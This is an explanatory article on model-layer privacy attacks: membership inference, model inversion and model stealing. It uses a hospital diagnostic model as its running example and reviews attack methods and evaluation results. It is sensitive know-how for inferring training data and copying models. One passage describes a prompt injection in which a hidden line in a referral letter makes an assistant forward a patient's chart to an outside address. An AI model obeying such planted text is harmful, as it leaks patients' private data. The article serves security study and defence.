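# Membership inference, model inversion and model stealing against deployed models, and how agent security checklists treat them

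## What does each attack take, and what access does it need?

Membership inference, model inversion and model stealing are attacks on a trained machine-learning model that don't require a break-in. Someone who can send inputs to the model and read its outputs may be able to learn whether a particular record was in its training data (membership inference), reconstruct private data (model inversion), or build a copy of the model (model stealing, often called model extraction). All three are model-layer attacks, meaning they target the training data, parameters or abilities encoded in the model itself. Agent-layer checklists, which list security risks for systems in which a model uses tools, keeps memory and takes actions, concentrate on weaknesses in the tools, permissions and software around the model. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy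 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace membership inference back to work on genomic statistics, where it was called tracing.

Suppose a hospital adapts a language model to its inpatient records to suggest diagnoses, and sells other clinics access through an interface. A clinic types in a case and gets an answer, but never sees the records or the model's files.

A customer running membership inference would already have all or part of a person's record, and would learn only whether that person was among the patients in the training data. How much that matters depends on who else is in the data. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) points to a model that predicts from blood tests whether cancer immunotherapy will work. Everyone in its training data has cancer, so membership reveals a cancer diagnosis. The same finding may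 be harmless for a model trained on the general population. The attack in the paper takes one query per record. On emergency-department records, it still worked well against some patients when the attacker had only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs.

Model inversion is an attempt to recover details that the customer does not have. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) showed that models can reproduce such details from their training data. They fine-tuned language models on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System, and the models regenerated 3,192 instances of protected health information, the American legal category for identifying medical data. In a manual review of 200 outputs, they found another 98 cases of potentially sensitive material outside that category, such as family relationships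 and treatment details. The researchers had both the models and the records, so an outsider with only an account would probably recover less.

In model stealing, the customer sends in a large number of cases, keeps the answers, and trains their own model on the pairs. At first this harms only the hospital, which loses what it was selling. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey (Wang and Luan, 2026), adds that the thief can then study the copy offline, without usage limits, and use it to prepare model inversion. Model stealing can therefore end up harming the patients too.

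### Training, loss and memorisation

A model is a large set of numbers, its parameters or weights. Training adjusts them, example by example, to reduce the loss, which measures how far the model's prediction is from the right answer. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss on a text is the average of −log p over the tokens.

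To produce those probabilities, the model first gives every class or token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 67%, 24% and 9%.

Few hospitals could train a language model from scratch. Instead, they fine-tune one that somebody else trained on a very large body of text, continuing its training on a smaller set of their own. Fine-tuning is meant to teach the model the general pattern of the new material. Memorisation is what the model retains of particular examples beyond that pattern. To measure it, Li and colleagues gave Me-LLaMA, a medical model with further training on clinical notes, 50 tokens from a collection of hospital records and checked whether the output matched the original for 30 tokens in a row. It did in 15.32% of cases, against 0.10%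 for Llama 2, the general model they used as a baseline. Some memorised text is useful, such as an accurately recalled clinical guideline, and some is boilerplate, but the same process also retains information about patients.

Membership inference exploits the fact that a model tends to have a lower loss on examples it trained on. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested Llemr, a clinical model fine-tuned on health records, on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 that its developers had held out. The average loss was 1.962 on the training pairs and 2.216 on the held-out pairs, which correspond to probabilities of about 14% and 11% per token. These are averages over thousands of pairs, but an attacker has to decide whether one particular pair was in the training data.

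Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this with permission to make small models from large ones. The same technique is called unauthorised distillation when the provider forbids it, and it is the subject of current disputes between commercial AI companies.

### Levels of access

What an attacker can do depends heavily on what the interface returns. From least to most:

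1. Label only. The customer sees the top answer, say "pneumonia", and nothing about how sure the model was.
2. Text only. This is the ordinary chat product. The customer can ask the same thing many times and compare the answers, which gives a rough idea of the probabilities behind them. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, built a membership attack for exactly this setting.
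3. Top probabilities. The interface adds a number to its answer ("78% chance of pneumonia"), or lists the few likeliest next tokens with their probabilities. A customer can then work out the loss on a text, but only where the actual next word appears on the list.
4. Full logits. The customer gets a score for every class or every token in the vocabulary, and can compute the loss on any text exactly.
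5. Embeddings. Some services return the list of numbers by which a model represents a text internally, mostly because it is useful for search.
6. Parameters. The attacker has the model's files, as everybody does once a developer publishes them, and can follow how each internal value responds to a change in the input.

Researchers group these levels of access into black-box (send inputs, read outputs), white-box (inspect the parameters) and, in between, grey-box (partial knowledge). An attacker who knows which public model the hospital started from, but has not seen the fine-tuned version, has grey-box access. The term "black-box" itself covers different levels of access. Nemecek and colleagues call their attack black-box, which fits the usual convention, but it needs the probability of every token. Niu and colleagues use "strict black-box" for an attacker who sees only text. Most published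 membership attacks on language models need the probabilities, so a result against a "black-box" model may not carry over to a chat window, which shows only text.

Each attack has nonetheless succeeded with very little access. The table draws on Wang and Luan's survey and the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. It has a separate row for training data extraction, which means getting a generative model to reproduce passages or images from its training data.

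| Attack | What it takes | Least access that has sufficed | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | One fact: whether a given record was in the training data | Label only for classifiers, text only for language models | The person in the record |
| Model inversion | Hidden data, such as a likeness of a training example, a confidential prompt or the text behind an embedding | Label only for classifiers, text only for prompts, embeddings for the text behind them | The person in the data, or the owner of the prompt |
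| Training data extraction | Passages or images from the training data, close to word for word | The model's ordinary output | The person in the data, or the author of the text |
| Model stealing | The model's behaviour, sometimes part of its parameters | Label only | The model's owner, and indirectly the people in its training data |

These are minimums from research settings. More detailed outputs usually make an attack easier or more accurate, so returning only labels instead of probabilities gives some protection but doesn't prevent every attack.

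### Neighbouring attacks and shifting names

Model stealing here means copying a model by querying it through a customer's account, with queries that may look like normal use. An intruder who breaks into the hospital's servers and copies the weight file also gets the model, and a perfect copy of it, but that is ordinary computer crime, and the hospital defends against it with the same security controls that protect its payroll. Some attacks fall between the two. For example, Vassilev and colleagues count as model extraction an attack that recovers a small network from the electromagnetic emissions of the hardware running it.

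Prompt injection is further away. The attacker smuggles instructions into something the model reads, and the model follows them. If a referral letter contained a hidden line telling the hospital's assistant to forward the patient's chart to an outside address, and the assistant did so, private data would leak. It would come from a file that the assistant had permission to open, however, and the leak would be just as bad if the model had memorised nothing. A useful test is to imagine the model cut off from all its tools and documents. Whatever an attacker can still get out of it is a model-layer problem. (A confidential prompt is the awkward case. The developer puts it in front of the model at run time, so it is not in the parameters, but an attacker can reconstruct it from the outputs.)

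That case is one reason why "inversion" has several meanings for language models. Authors use the word for recovering training data, recovering a hidden prompt from the outputs it produced, and turning an embedding back into its original text. The meaning is more consistent for classifiers, where the attacker picks an output, such as a class, and searches for an input that would produce it. Vassilev and colleagues stress that this yields a representative of the class that is similar to the training images, not the images themselves. That distinction is less reassuring for a face recogniser, where each class is one person and a representative of the class is a picture of that person.

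Training data extraction involves prompting and sampling a model until it repeats some of its training data. Some recent taxonomies give it its own entry. Wang and Luan list it beside inversion and membership inference, and Vassilev and colleagues also define it separately. But *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) puts training data extraction and prompt theft under "model extraction", along with copying a model's behaviour. If "extraction" is ticked off on a security checklist, it is therefore worth asking which of the three it refers to.

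### Why average accuracy misleads

Membership inference is the easiest of the three attacks to evaluate badly. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines the task as a game. A challenger trains a model on a random sample of data and tosses a coin. Depending on the result, the challenger gives the attacker either a record from the training set or a new one from the same source. The attacker may query the model and must say whether the record was in the training set. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and for years researchers reported how far above 50% their attacks scored.

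Carlini and colleagues use two hypothetical attacks to show the problem with judging attacks by average accuracy. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about the rest. Attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only A is a practical threat to users.

The problem also occurs in practice. The same researchers trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and ran the simplest membership attack, which labels a record a member if its loss is below some threshold. The attack was 60% accurate overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should be the likeliest members, it was right only 48% of the time, worse than random guessing. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it was right every time. The attack was therefore best at identifying images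 that were not in the training data, which is not much of a privacy breach. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, a recent review, still gives 60–70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as its evidence of leakage.

Another common summary, the AUC, is the chance that the attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5, and Attack A has an AUC of about 0.51. The AUC has a similar flaw, because it averages over all thresholds, including those at which the attack wrongly labels half of all non-members as members. *ImpMIA* (2025) points out that accuracy treats both kinds of error alike, even though labelling a non-member as a member undermines the whole attack, while missing a member usually matters little to the attacker.

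Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the false-positive rate (the share of non-members the attack wrongly calls members) at a very low value, such as 0.1%, and reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members it finds). By this measure, the 60%-accurate attack finds 0% of members. At low false-positive rates, their likelihood-ratio attack found ten times as many members as earlier attacks.

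The hospital example shows why the false-positive rate has to be so low. Nemecek and colleagues identified 1.46% of members in their attack on Llemr, at a false-positive rate of 1%. If 10,000 of the 200,000 people in the hospital's region are in the training data, and an attacker holds records on all 200,000, those rates would produce 146 correct accusations and 1,900 wrong ones. An accusation would be right about 7% of the time, compared with 5% for picking names at random. Niu and colleagues report a much stronger result on commercial models (GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku), identifying an average of 42% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%. If the same rates held for the hospital, which is a generous assumption, the attacker would make 4,200 correct accusations and 9,500 wrong ones. An attack that identified only 10% of members, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1%,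 would be right 84% of the time.

Even this measure pools all patients, and risk varies enormously between them. For each of several medical datasets, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on random subsets of the patients, then compared how confident the models were on each record when it was and wasn't in their training data. For most patients, including the record made hardly any difference. For a few, the models' confidence showed almost perfectly whether the record had been included, even though the pooled result for the whole dataset was close to guessing. An outside attacker, with one target and fewer models for comparison, may do worse than this audit, but a hospital that looked only at the pooled figure would miss those patients.

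False positives are also unevenly spread across subgroups. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) reports subgroups in which the false-positive rate was up to several thousand times the rate for the whole dataset. If the overall rate is 1 in 10,000, a rate 3,000 times as high means that 30% of the non-members in a subgroup are wrongly classified as members.

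## How does membership inference work?

The simplest attack, the loss threshold, labels a record a member if the model's loss on it is low enough. Carlini and colleagues credit it to *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017). With a threshold of 0.1, the attacker labels a record a member if the model gives the right answer a probability above about 90%. The attack needs only one query per record, and the attacker doesn't have to train any models.

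A clear photograph of a truck that looks like hundreds of other trucks is easy to classify, so it gets a low loss whether or not it was in the training data. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared the losses on individual images with and without each image in the training set. Some images had a low loss even when left out, and others were hard to fit even when included. A single loss threshold therefore labels easy non-members as members and misses hard members, which is why the attack does so badly at low false-positive rates.

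### Shadow models

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) had the attacker train several "shadow models" to imitate the target. The attacker doesn't know what the target trained on, but knows exactly which records went into each shadow model, and so can label a large collection of shadow model outputs "in" or "out". For each class the target can output, the attacker trains a classifier to tell the two labels apart. The attacker then applies the matching classifier to the target's output on the record in question.

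Shokri and colleagues tried this attack on the commercial services of the time, which trained a model on a customer's data without revealing how. For models trained on 10,000 retail purchase records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% against Google's service and 74% against Amazon's. It was still 90% accurate against Google's when the shadow models were trained only on synthetic records. Accuracy on Texas hospital discharge records was over 70%.

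These figures are average accuracies and have all the problems of that measure. In a rerun by Carlini and colleagues on a CIFAR-10 model, the attack was 59.6% accurate but found only 0.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attack accounts for differences in difficulty between classes, but not between individual records.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues uses shadow models, which most later papers call reference models, to estimate that difficulty directly. For one record, it goes like this:

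1. The attacker gathers data resembling the target's training data, draws many random subsets of it, and makes sure that half of them contain the record.
2. They train a reference model on each subset.
3. They look up each model's confidence p in the right answer for the record, and convert it to log(p/(1−p)).
4. They fit one normal distribution (a bell curve) to the values from models trained with the record, and another to the values from models trained without it.
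5. They query the target, convert its confidence in the same way, and divide the height of the "with" curve at that value by the height of the "without" curve. If this likelihood ratio is above a threshold, they call the record a member.

The conversion in step 3 matters because raw confidences cluster just below 1, where a normal distribution fits badly. On the new scale, 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9, and Carlini and colleagues found that the converted values are roughly normal. A normal distribution is defined by its mean and variance, so the attacker can estimate very small probabilities from a modest number of models. With 256 reference models, an attack that only counted how many gave a confidence as high as the target's could not aim for a false-positive rate below 1 in 256, or about 0.4%.

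Suppose the converted values for a record average 4 in models trained with it and 2 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The target gives the right answer a probability of 0.98, which converts to log(0.98/0.02) = 3.89. The "with" curve is at 99% of its peak there and the "without" curve is at 17%, so the ratio is about 6.

How convincing that is depends on how likely membership was to begin with. If the attacker started at 50%, the odds go from 1:1 to 6:1, and the probability rises to about 86%. If only 1% of the people they might ask about are in the data, the odds go from 1:99 to 6:99, and the probability rises to about 6%. To get from 1% to 90%, the attacker would need a ratio of 891. For this record, the model's confidence would have to be about 99.8%, a level that fewer than 1 in 100 models trained on the record would reach.

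For an easy record whose averages are 4.2 with it and 4 without it, the same confidence of 0.98 gives a ratio slightly below 1, which is no evidence of membership. This record and the previous one both have a loss of 0.02, so a loss threshold would treat them identically.

Carlini and colleagues also measured how much each part of the attack contributes, using CIFAR-10 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Giving each record its own threshold raised the share of members found from zero to 1.7%, and converting the confidences and fitting normal distributions raised it to 5.6%. They then queried the target model on 18 shifted and mirrored copies of each image, because it had been trained on such copies, and the share rose to 8.4%.

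That result took 256 reference models. At six minutes each, they would take about 26 hours to train one after another. The attacker can reuse them for every record in the dataset, but has to train new ones for a record outside it. The paper's offline version avoids this. The attacker trains models only without the record, then checks how unlikely the target's confidence would be if the record were a non-member. In the worked example, about 3% of models trained without the record would be as confident as the target.

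With 256 reference models, the full attack found these shares of members:

| Target model | At a false-positive rate of 0.1% | At a false-positive rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes of image) | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 27.6% | 11.2% |

The researchers had trained both targets themselves, on 25,000 images each. They also attacked CIFAR-10 models that someone else had trained and published. Against one of these, the attack found 5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or 4% when the reference models had a different architecture from the target. The attack was much less effective against a small language model, finding only 1.4% of its training sentences.

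### Getting by with fewer reference models

Few attackers want to train 256 copies of a large model. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) introduces the robust membership inference attack (RMIA), which is designed to work with only a handful. It differs from earlier attacks mainly by comparing the record with other records from the same population, in addition to comparing the target model with other models.

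For the record x, the attacker divides the target's confidence by the average confidence of the reference models. If the target gives 0.98 and the reference models average 0.70, the result is 1.4. On its own, this number is hard to read. The target may simply be a more confident model than the others, on everything. So the attacker computes the same quotient for a few thousand records z that were not in the training data, and scores x by the share of them it beats:

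score(x) = share of z for which [p(x | target) / p(x)] ÷ [p(z | target) / p(z)] ≥ γ

Here p(x) and p(z) are the averages over the reference models, and γ is a margin of at least 1. If γ is 1 and the attacker labels as members only records that beat 99.9% of the population, the expected false-positive rate is 0.1%. Ideally, half of the models used to compute p(x) would have been trained on x. A version that needs less compute uses only models that were not trained on x and scales the average up to compensate.

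Zarifzadeh and colleagues compared the two attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. The table gives the share of members each attack found. In the last row, half the reference models had trained on the record, and in the other rows none had.

| Reference models | LiRA, CIFAR-10 | RMIA, CIFAR-10 | LiRA, CIFAR-100 | RMIA, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48% | 1.19% | 0.54% | 2.06% |
| 4 | 0.97% | 2.91% | 2.26% | 7.05% |
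| 127 | 1.37% | 4.18% | 2.53% | 11.45% |
| 254 (half with the record) | 3.39% | 4.31% | 10.85% | 11.35% |

RMIA is clearly ahead when the attacker can't train models on the record. With 254 models, the difference is small. LiRA's poor results in the upper rows conflict with the original LiRA paper, in which the offline version found at most a fifth fewer members than the full attack at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Zarifzadeh and colleagues could not reproduce that result with the original code.

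RMIA still needs many population records, which its designers estimate at about 10% of the training set's size. Its score is a count over these records, so with 100 of them it can only change in steps of 1%. Tao and Shokri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, replace the count with an average of the logarithms of the same ratios, which makes the score continuous and removes the need to choose γ. They report better results than RMIA on tables, images and text, with far fewer population records.

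### When the model returns only a label

All of these attacks need the target model's confidence scores, so one obvious precaution is to return only the top answer. The attacker can still guess that every record the model misclassifies is a non-member and every other record is a member. If half the records are members, this "gap attack" has an accuracy of 1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2. For a model that is right on 97% of its training images and 69% of new ones, the attack is 64% accurate. To do better, an attacker has to work out the model's confidence in its answers.

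Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, infer membership from labels alone by changing a record slightly and checking whether its label changes. Their reasoning comes from logistic regression, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Its confidence on a record depends only on the record's distance from the boundary, so an attacker who can measure the distance can work out the confidence. The link is looser for neural networks, but records that can be distorted more before their label changes are still more likely to be members. The attacker can estimate the distance with a search along the boundary, or more crudely by adding random noise many times and counting how often the label stays the same.

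This worked about as well as attacks with full access to the confidence scores. It also worked against defences that had stopped earlier attacks by adding noise to the scores while leaving the labels unchanged. In the same year, *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) reported a similar link between membership and distance to the model's decision boundary. It also described a transfer attack, in which the attacker uses the target model to label some data, trains a local copy on that data, and attacks the copy's confidence scores.

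Both studies were done before researchers paid much attention to low false-positive rates. Choquette-Choo and colleagues measured success by overall accuracy, on models that had heavily overfitted small training sets. *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) tested the earlier label-only attacks on a CIFAR-10 model. At settings that found over 1% of members, no more than 71.4% of the records the attacks flagged as members were actually members. The strongest of those attacks needed about 6,000 queries per record, which is expensive and easy for a provider to notice.

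The attack by Peng and colleagues needs only one query to the target model. The attacker trains surrogate models on similar data without the record, then distorts the record just enough that those models should misclassify it. The attacker sends the distorted version to the target. If the target still gives the right label, it probably trained on the original. On CIFAR-10, 96.2% of the records the attack identified as members were members. It improves on earlier attacks by tailoring the amount of distortion to each record, much as LiRA tailors its threshold. However, the attacker needs a dataset like the target's, which some older attacks did not require. If Peng and colleagues tested on equal numbers of members and non-members, as is usual, only about 20% of the records the attack identified would be members in a population where 1% are.

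### Testing LiRA under realistic conditions

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) challenge these results most thoroughly in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, concluding that earlier evaluations overstated LiRA's effectiveness. They kept the attacker strong, with 256 reference models and data from the same distribution as the target's, but changed the conditions around the attack.

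The most important change was to the target models. The baseline followed the original LiRA experiments, and it overfit more than its accuracy suggests. On CIFAR-10 it classified 99.9% of training images and 93.6% of new ones correctly, but its average loss was 71 times higher on the new images, and its predictions were far more confident on the images it had trained on. The researchers trained a second set of models with stronger measures against overfitting, such as more varied distortions of the training images and randomly switching off parts of the network during training. For a third set they added transfer learning, which means fine-tuning a model already trained on a large general collection of images, in this case ImageNet.

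Jebreel and colleagues also had the attacker set the threshold from the reference models alone. Earlier studies usually picked the threshold that gave the desired false-positive rate on the target itself, which requires knowing who the members are. Jebreel and colleagues then calculated how many accusations would be correct if only 1% or 10% of candidates were members. The last column of this table uses 1% and a threshold aimed at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. The two columns before it use the older, more generous method of setting the threshold.

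| CIFAR-10 target | Loss on new images ÷ loss on training images | Accuracy on new images | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Members found at 0.001% | Correct accusations if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71 | 93.6% | 10.3% | 4.0% | 95% |
| Less overfitting | 1.9 | 94.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 67% |
| Less overfitting and transfer learning | 1.4 | 97.0% | 0.5% | 0.07% | 49% |

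On CIFAR-100, the share of members the attack found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% also fell, from 15.8% to 3.1% and then to 2.4%. On a set of traffic-sign photographs, where even the baseline model had a loss ratio of only 1.4, the attack found 0.3% of members before any of the extra measures. On the fourth dataset, of shopping records, the share fell from 4.5% to 0.8%.

Against an overfitted model, LiRA remained reliable with realistic thresholds and few members in the population, as the 95% in the first row shows. The attack lost most of its power when the target was better trained, and a threshold that suited the reference models no longer suited the target. On the CIFAR-10 models with less overfitting, the actual false-positive rate averaged 0.033%, over 30 times the rate the attacker was aiming for, and it varied so much between targets that an attacker could not have known which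 accusations to trust. Aiming for a higher rate doesn't help. At 0.1%, with members making up 1% of the population, only 22% of accusations against those models were correct, and only 5% after transfer learning.

The researchers then repeated the procedure 12 times, changing only the random seed. At a target rate of 0.001%, the attack flagged 4,833 different images in at least one run, but only 367 in all 12. The full ranking of images from most to least exposed was much steadier, with an average correlation of 0.83 between runs. This mostly matters to a hospital that wants a list of its most exposed patients, which would do better to take a large group from the top of the ranking than to rely on the records flagged in one run. It is less reassuring for the patients, because a record exposed only by chance in one training run is still exposed if that run produced the model on sale.

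Transfer learning looks excellent in Jebreel and colleagues' experiments partly because the attack targeted only the fine-tuning data. The model had learned much of what it needed from ImageNet, and the experiments didn't test for membership in ImageNet. They also covered only classifiers, and Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model on hospital records led to a good deal of memorisation.

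The two groups of researchers disagree about how RMIA compares with LiRA when the attacker has many reference models. Jebreel and colleagues focused on LiRA because other comparisons had found it stronger with more than 128 reference models, whereas Zarifzadeh and colleagues found RMIA equal or slightly better at low false-positive rates even with 254. They agree more about attackers with fewer resources. Jebreel and colleagues also found the offline version of LiRA far weaker than the full one, identifying 3.3% of members compared with 10.3% on the CIFAR-10 baseline.

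### What makes a model or a record vulnerable

Overfitting comes up in all of these studies. Yeom and colleagues measured an attacker's advantage as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, and proved that for some attacks it grows in proportion to the gap between the loss on new records and the loss on training records. They also proved that differential privacy limits this advantage. Overfitting is therefore enough to make a model vulnerable, but they showed that it isn't necessary. A malicious training procedure can produce a model that performs almost as well on new data as on training data, yet still reveals exactly which records were in the training set to an attacker who knows how to query it.

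A developer who looks only at accuracy can also misjudge how vulnerable an ordinarily trained model is. Carlini and colleagues found CIFAR-10 models with identical gaps between training and test accuracy, yet one was 100 times as vulnerable as the other. The ratio between training and test loss seems to be a better warning sign. Across 41 training set-ups, Jebreel and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.78 between that ratio and the share of members LiRA identified. A developer can calculate the ratio in minutes without running an attack, though a correlation of that size leaves room for exceptions.

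Unusual records are easier to identify. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual images to the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set. For each image, they divided the distance between the means of LiRA's two bell curves by the sum of the standard deviations. The record in the worked example would score 1. Normal CIFAR-10 images clustered around 0, and images of the same kinds of object from another source scored somewhat higher. Images with deliberately wrong labels scored much higher, because a model can learn a wrong label only by memorising it. In hospital data, the equivalents would be patients with rare conditions and patients with a miscoded diagnosis.

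Small training sets also help the attacker. Choquette-Choo and colleagues varied the training set from 100 to 10,000 images, and every attack they tried became less accurate as the set grew. With four reference models, RMIA found 7.05% of members on CIFAR-100 but only 0.45% on ImageNet, which is about 20 times larger. Overfitting doesn't fully explain this, since Carlini and colleagues found that, at low false-positive rates, ImageNet models were harder to attack than CIFAR-10 models that generalised better.

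Finally, the attacker needs the record itself, usually with its correct label, and enough similar data to train reference models. That data doesn't have to overlap with the target's training data. In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues gave the attacker separate images from the same distribution, and LiRA did just as well. It found fewer members when the images came from a different source. Guessing the target's architecture slightly wrong made little difference, and the choice of optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters during training) also mattered little. Guessing wrong about how the developer had distorted the training images reduced the attack's success the most. For the hospital, another hospital with similar patients is therefore a more capable attacker than a stranger with a customer account.

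## Can anyone tell whether a text was in a language model's training data?

If a large language model was trained on web text, usually no one can tell whether a particular text was in its training data. LiRA does better than chance against such models in tests that researchers design to favor it as much as possible, but it is wrong about individual texts too often to support an accusation. Attacks work better against models fine-tuned on a small dataset, like the one the hospital is selling.

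### Why pre-trained models are hard targets

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns from an enormous collection of general text. Developers often train the model on this collection only once, so a single page changes the parameters very little. The original LiRA experiments, by contrast, trained image classifiers on the same 25,000 pictures many times.

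Texts also overlap with each other, which photographs mostly don't. If a news site reprints an agency report with one word changed, and only the reprint is in the training data, the original counts as a non-member. The model will still predict the original very well, and an attack that flags it as a member will be marked wrong. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026), which proposes a new black-box attack, attributes the mixed results of earlier methods to this overlap and the scale of the data.

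Few researchers can afford to train reference models of this size, so most attacks on language models instead correct the loss in ways that take less computation. One adjusts it for how well an ordinary file compressor shrinks the text, since repetitive text is easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on it. Another, Min-K%, uses only the least likely tokens in the text, on the theory that text outside the training data contains more tokens with very low probability. A third compares the loss on the text with the loss on slightly altered versions.

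In 2024, Duan, Suri and colleagues tested such attacks in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* and found that they all performed poorly. Their benchmark, MIMIR, uses the Pile, a public collection of text used to train the Pythia family of open models. The Pile's creators shuffled the texts before setting some aside, so members and non-members come from the same sources and periods.

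Later attacks have not done much better. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, ran seven kinds of attack on MIMIR, including their own. Against the largest Pythia model they tested, which has 6.9 billion parameters, the plain loss attack had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.53 on six of the seven kinds of text. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it found between 0.4% and 1.1% of members in those six, where guessing would find 1%. The exception was code from GitHub, where it found 13.2%. This could be partly because the benchmark drops non-members that overlap heavily with members. Code is full of boilerplate, so the remaining non-members may be more unusual than the members.

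Their own attack, InfoRMIA, is the continuous version of RMIA. To apply it to language models, Tao and Shokri score each token separately, comparing the actual next token with every other token in the vocabulary:

score = log[p(token | target) / p(token)] + D(p ‖ p_target)

Here p is the average prediction of the reference models. The first term measures how much more likely the actual token is under the target model than under p. If its probability is 10% under p and 40% under the target, the term is log 4, or about 1.4. The second term measures how much the target's predictions for every possible token at that point differ from p. The attacker averages the scores over the text.

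In the tests on Pythia, the only reference model was a small one saved after a single training step, which had learned almost nothing and so couldn't correct for much. At a false-positive rate of 1%, InfoRMIA found on average 2.9% of the largest model's training texts, compared with 2.5% for the plain loss. At 0.1%, InfoRMIA found 0.3% and the plain loss found 0.8%. The 2025 preprint called InfoRMIA the strongest attack on this benchmark. The 2026 paper by Tao and Shokri softened this to "one of the strongest", which still seems too strong at the 0.1% rate.

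### Comparing old texts with new ones

Other studies reported much better results, with AUCs of around 0.8. Most developers don't publish their training data, so these studies took texts from before a model's training cutoff as members and texts from after it as non-members. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, illustrate the problem with this split using Wikipedia articles, where the members date from before 2017 and the non-members from after the start of 2023. If an article mentions a referendum in February 2023, its text alone shows that it belongs to the second group, without any use of the language model.

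In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr compared published attacks with blind baselines, which guess membership from the text alone, without querying the model. The baselines outperformed the attacks. If a blind baseline does as well as an attack on the same benchmark, the attack's score is not evidence that the model leaked anything. When researchers remove the difference in dates between member and non-member texts, the attacks lose most of their success.

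The same question applies to the results that Niu and colleagues reported on commercial models. Because the training data is secret, their figures are only as reliable as their method for deciding which texts were in it.

### What a strong attack achieves

The poor results on MIMIR could have meant that the attacks were weak, or that the models held little trace of which texts they were trained on. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 reference models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The models used the architecture of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. Their training texts came from C4, a public collection of web pages.

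In most experiments, the researchers trained 128 reference models on random halves of a pool of texts, then used LiRA against another model trained on a random half. The attacker knew the target's architecture, its training procedure and the pool its data came from, which no outsider knows about a commercial model. Increasing the number of reference models from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

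For the main tests, Hayes and colleagues trained models in the usual way, with one pass over the data and about 20 tokens per parameter. LiRA clearly beat chance, but its AUC never reached 0.7:

| Target model's parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

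The researchers had expected vulnerability to stay constant as model size increased, because larger models also got more data, and they offer only tentative explanations for why it rose and fell. When they trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, larger models were consistently more vulnerable. Size therefore seems to increase the risk, but in ordinary training the extra data offsets it.

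Training on the same texts more than once mattered more. The attack on a 44-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over the training data, and 0.744 when the researchers instead trained the model for two passes over half as much data. For a 140-million-parameter model trained on only about 524,000 texts, the AUC rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and the attack was almost perfect after 13. Removing near-duplicates from C4 barely changed the AUC (0.683 before and 0.680 after), but this took out only about 4% of the texts.

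AUC can obscure a small group of badly exposed texts, so LiRA's most confident guesses should be checked separately. For the 140-million-parameter model, LiRA ranked roughly 14 million candidates, half of them members. Of the top 1,000, 713 were members and 287 were not. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.004%, but it identifies only about 1 in 10,000 members. If 1% of the candidates had been members, only about 2% of those guesses would have been right.

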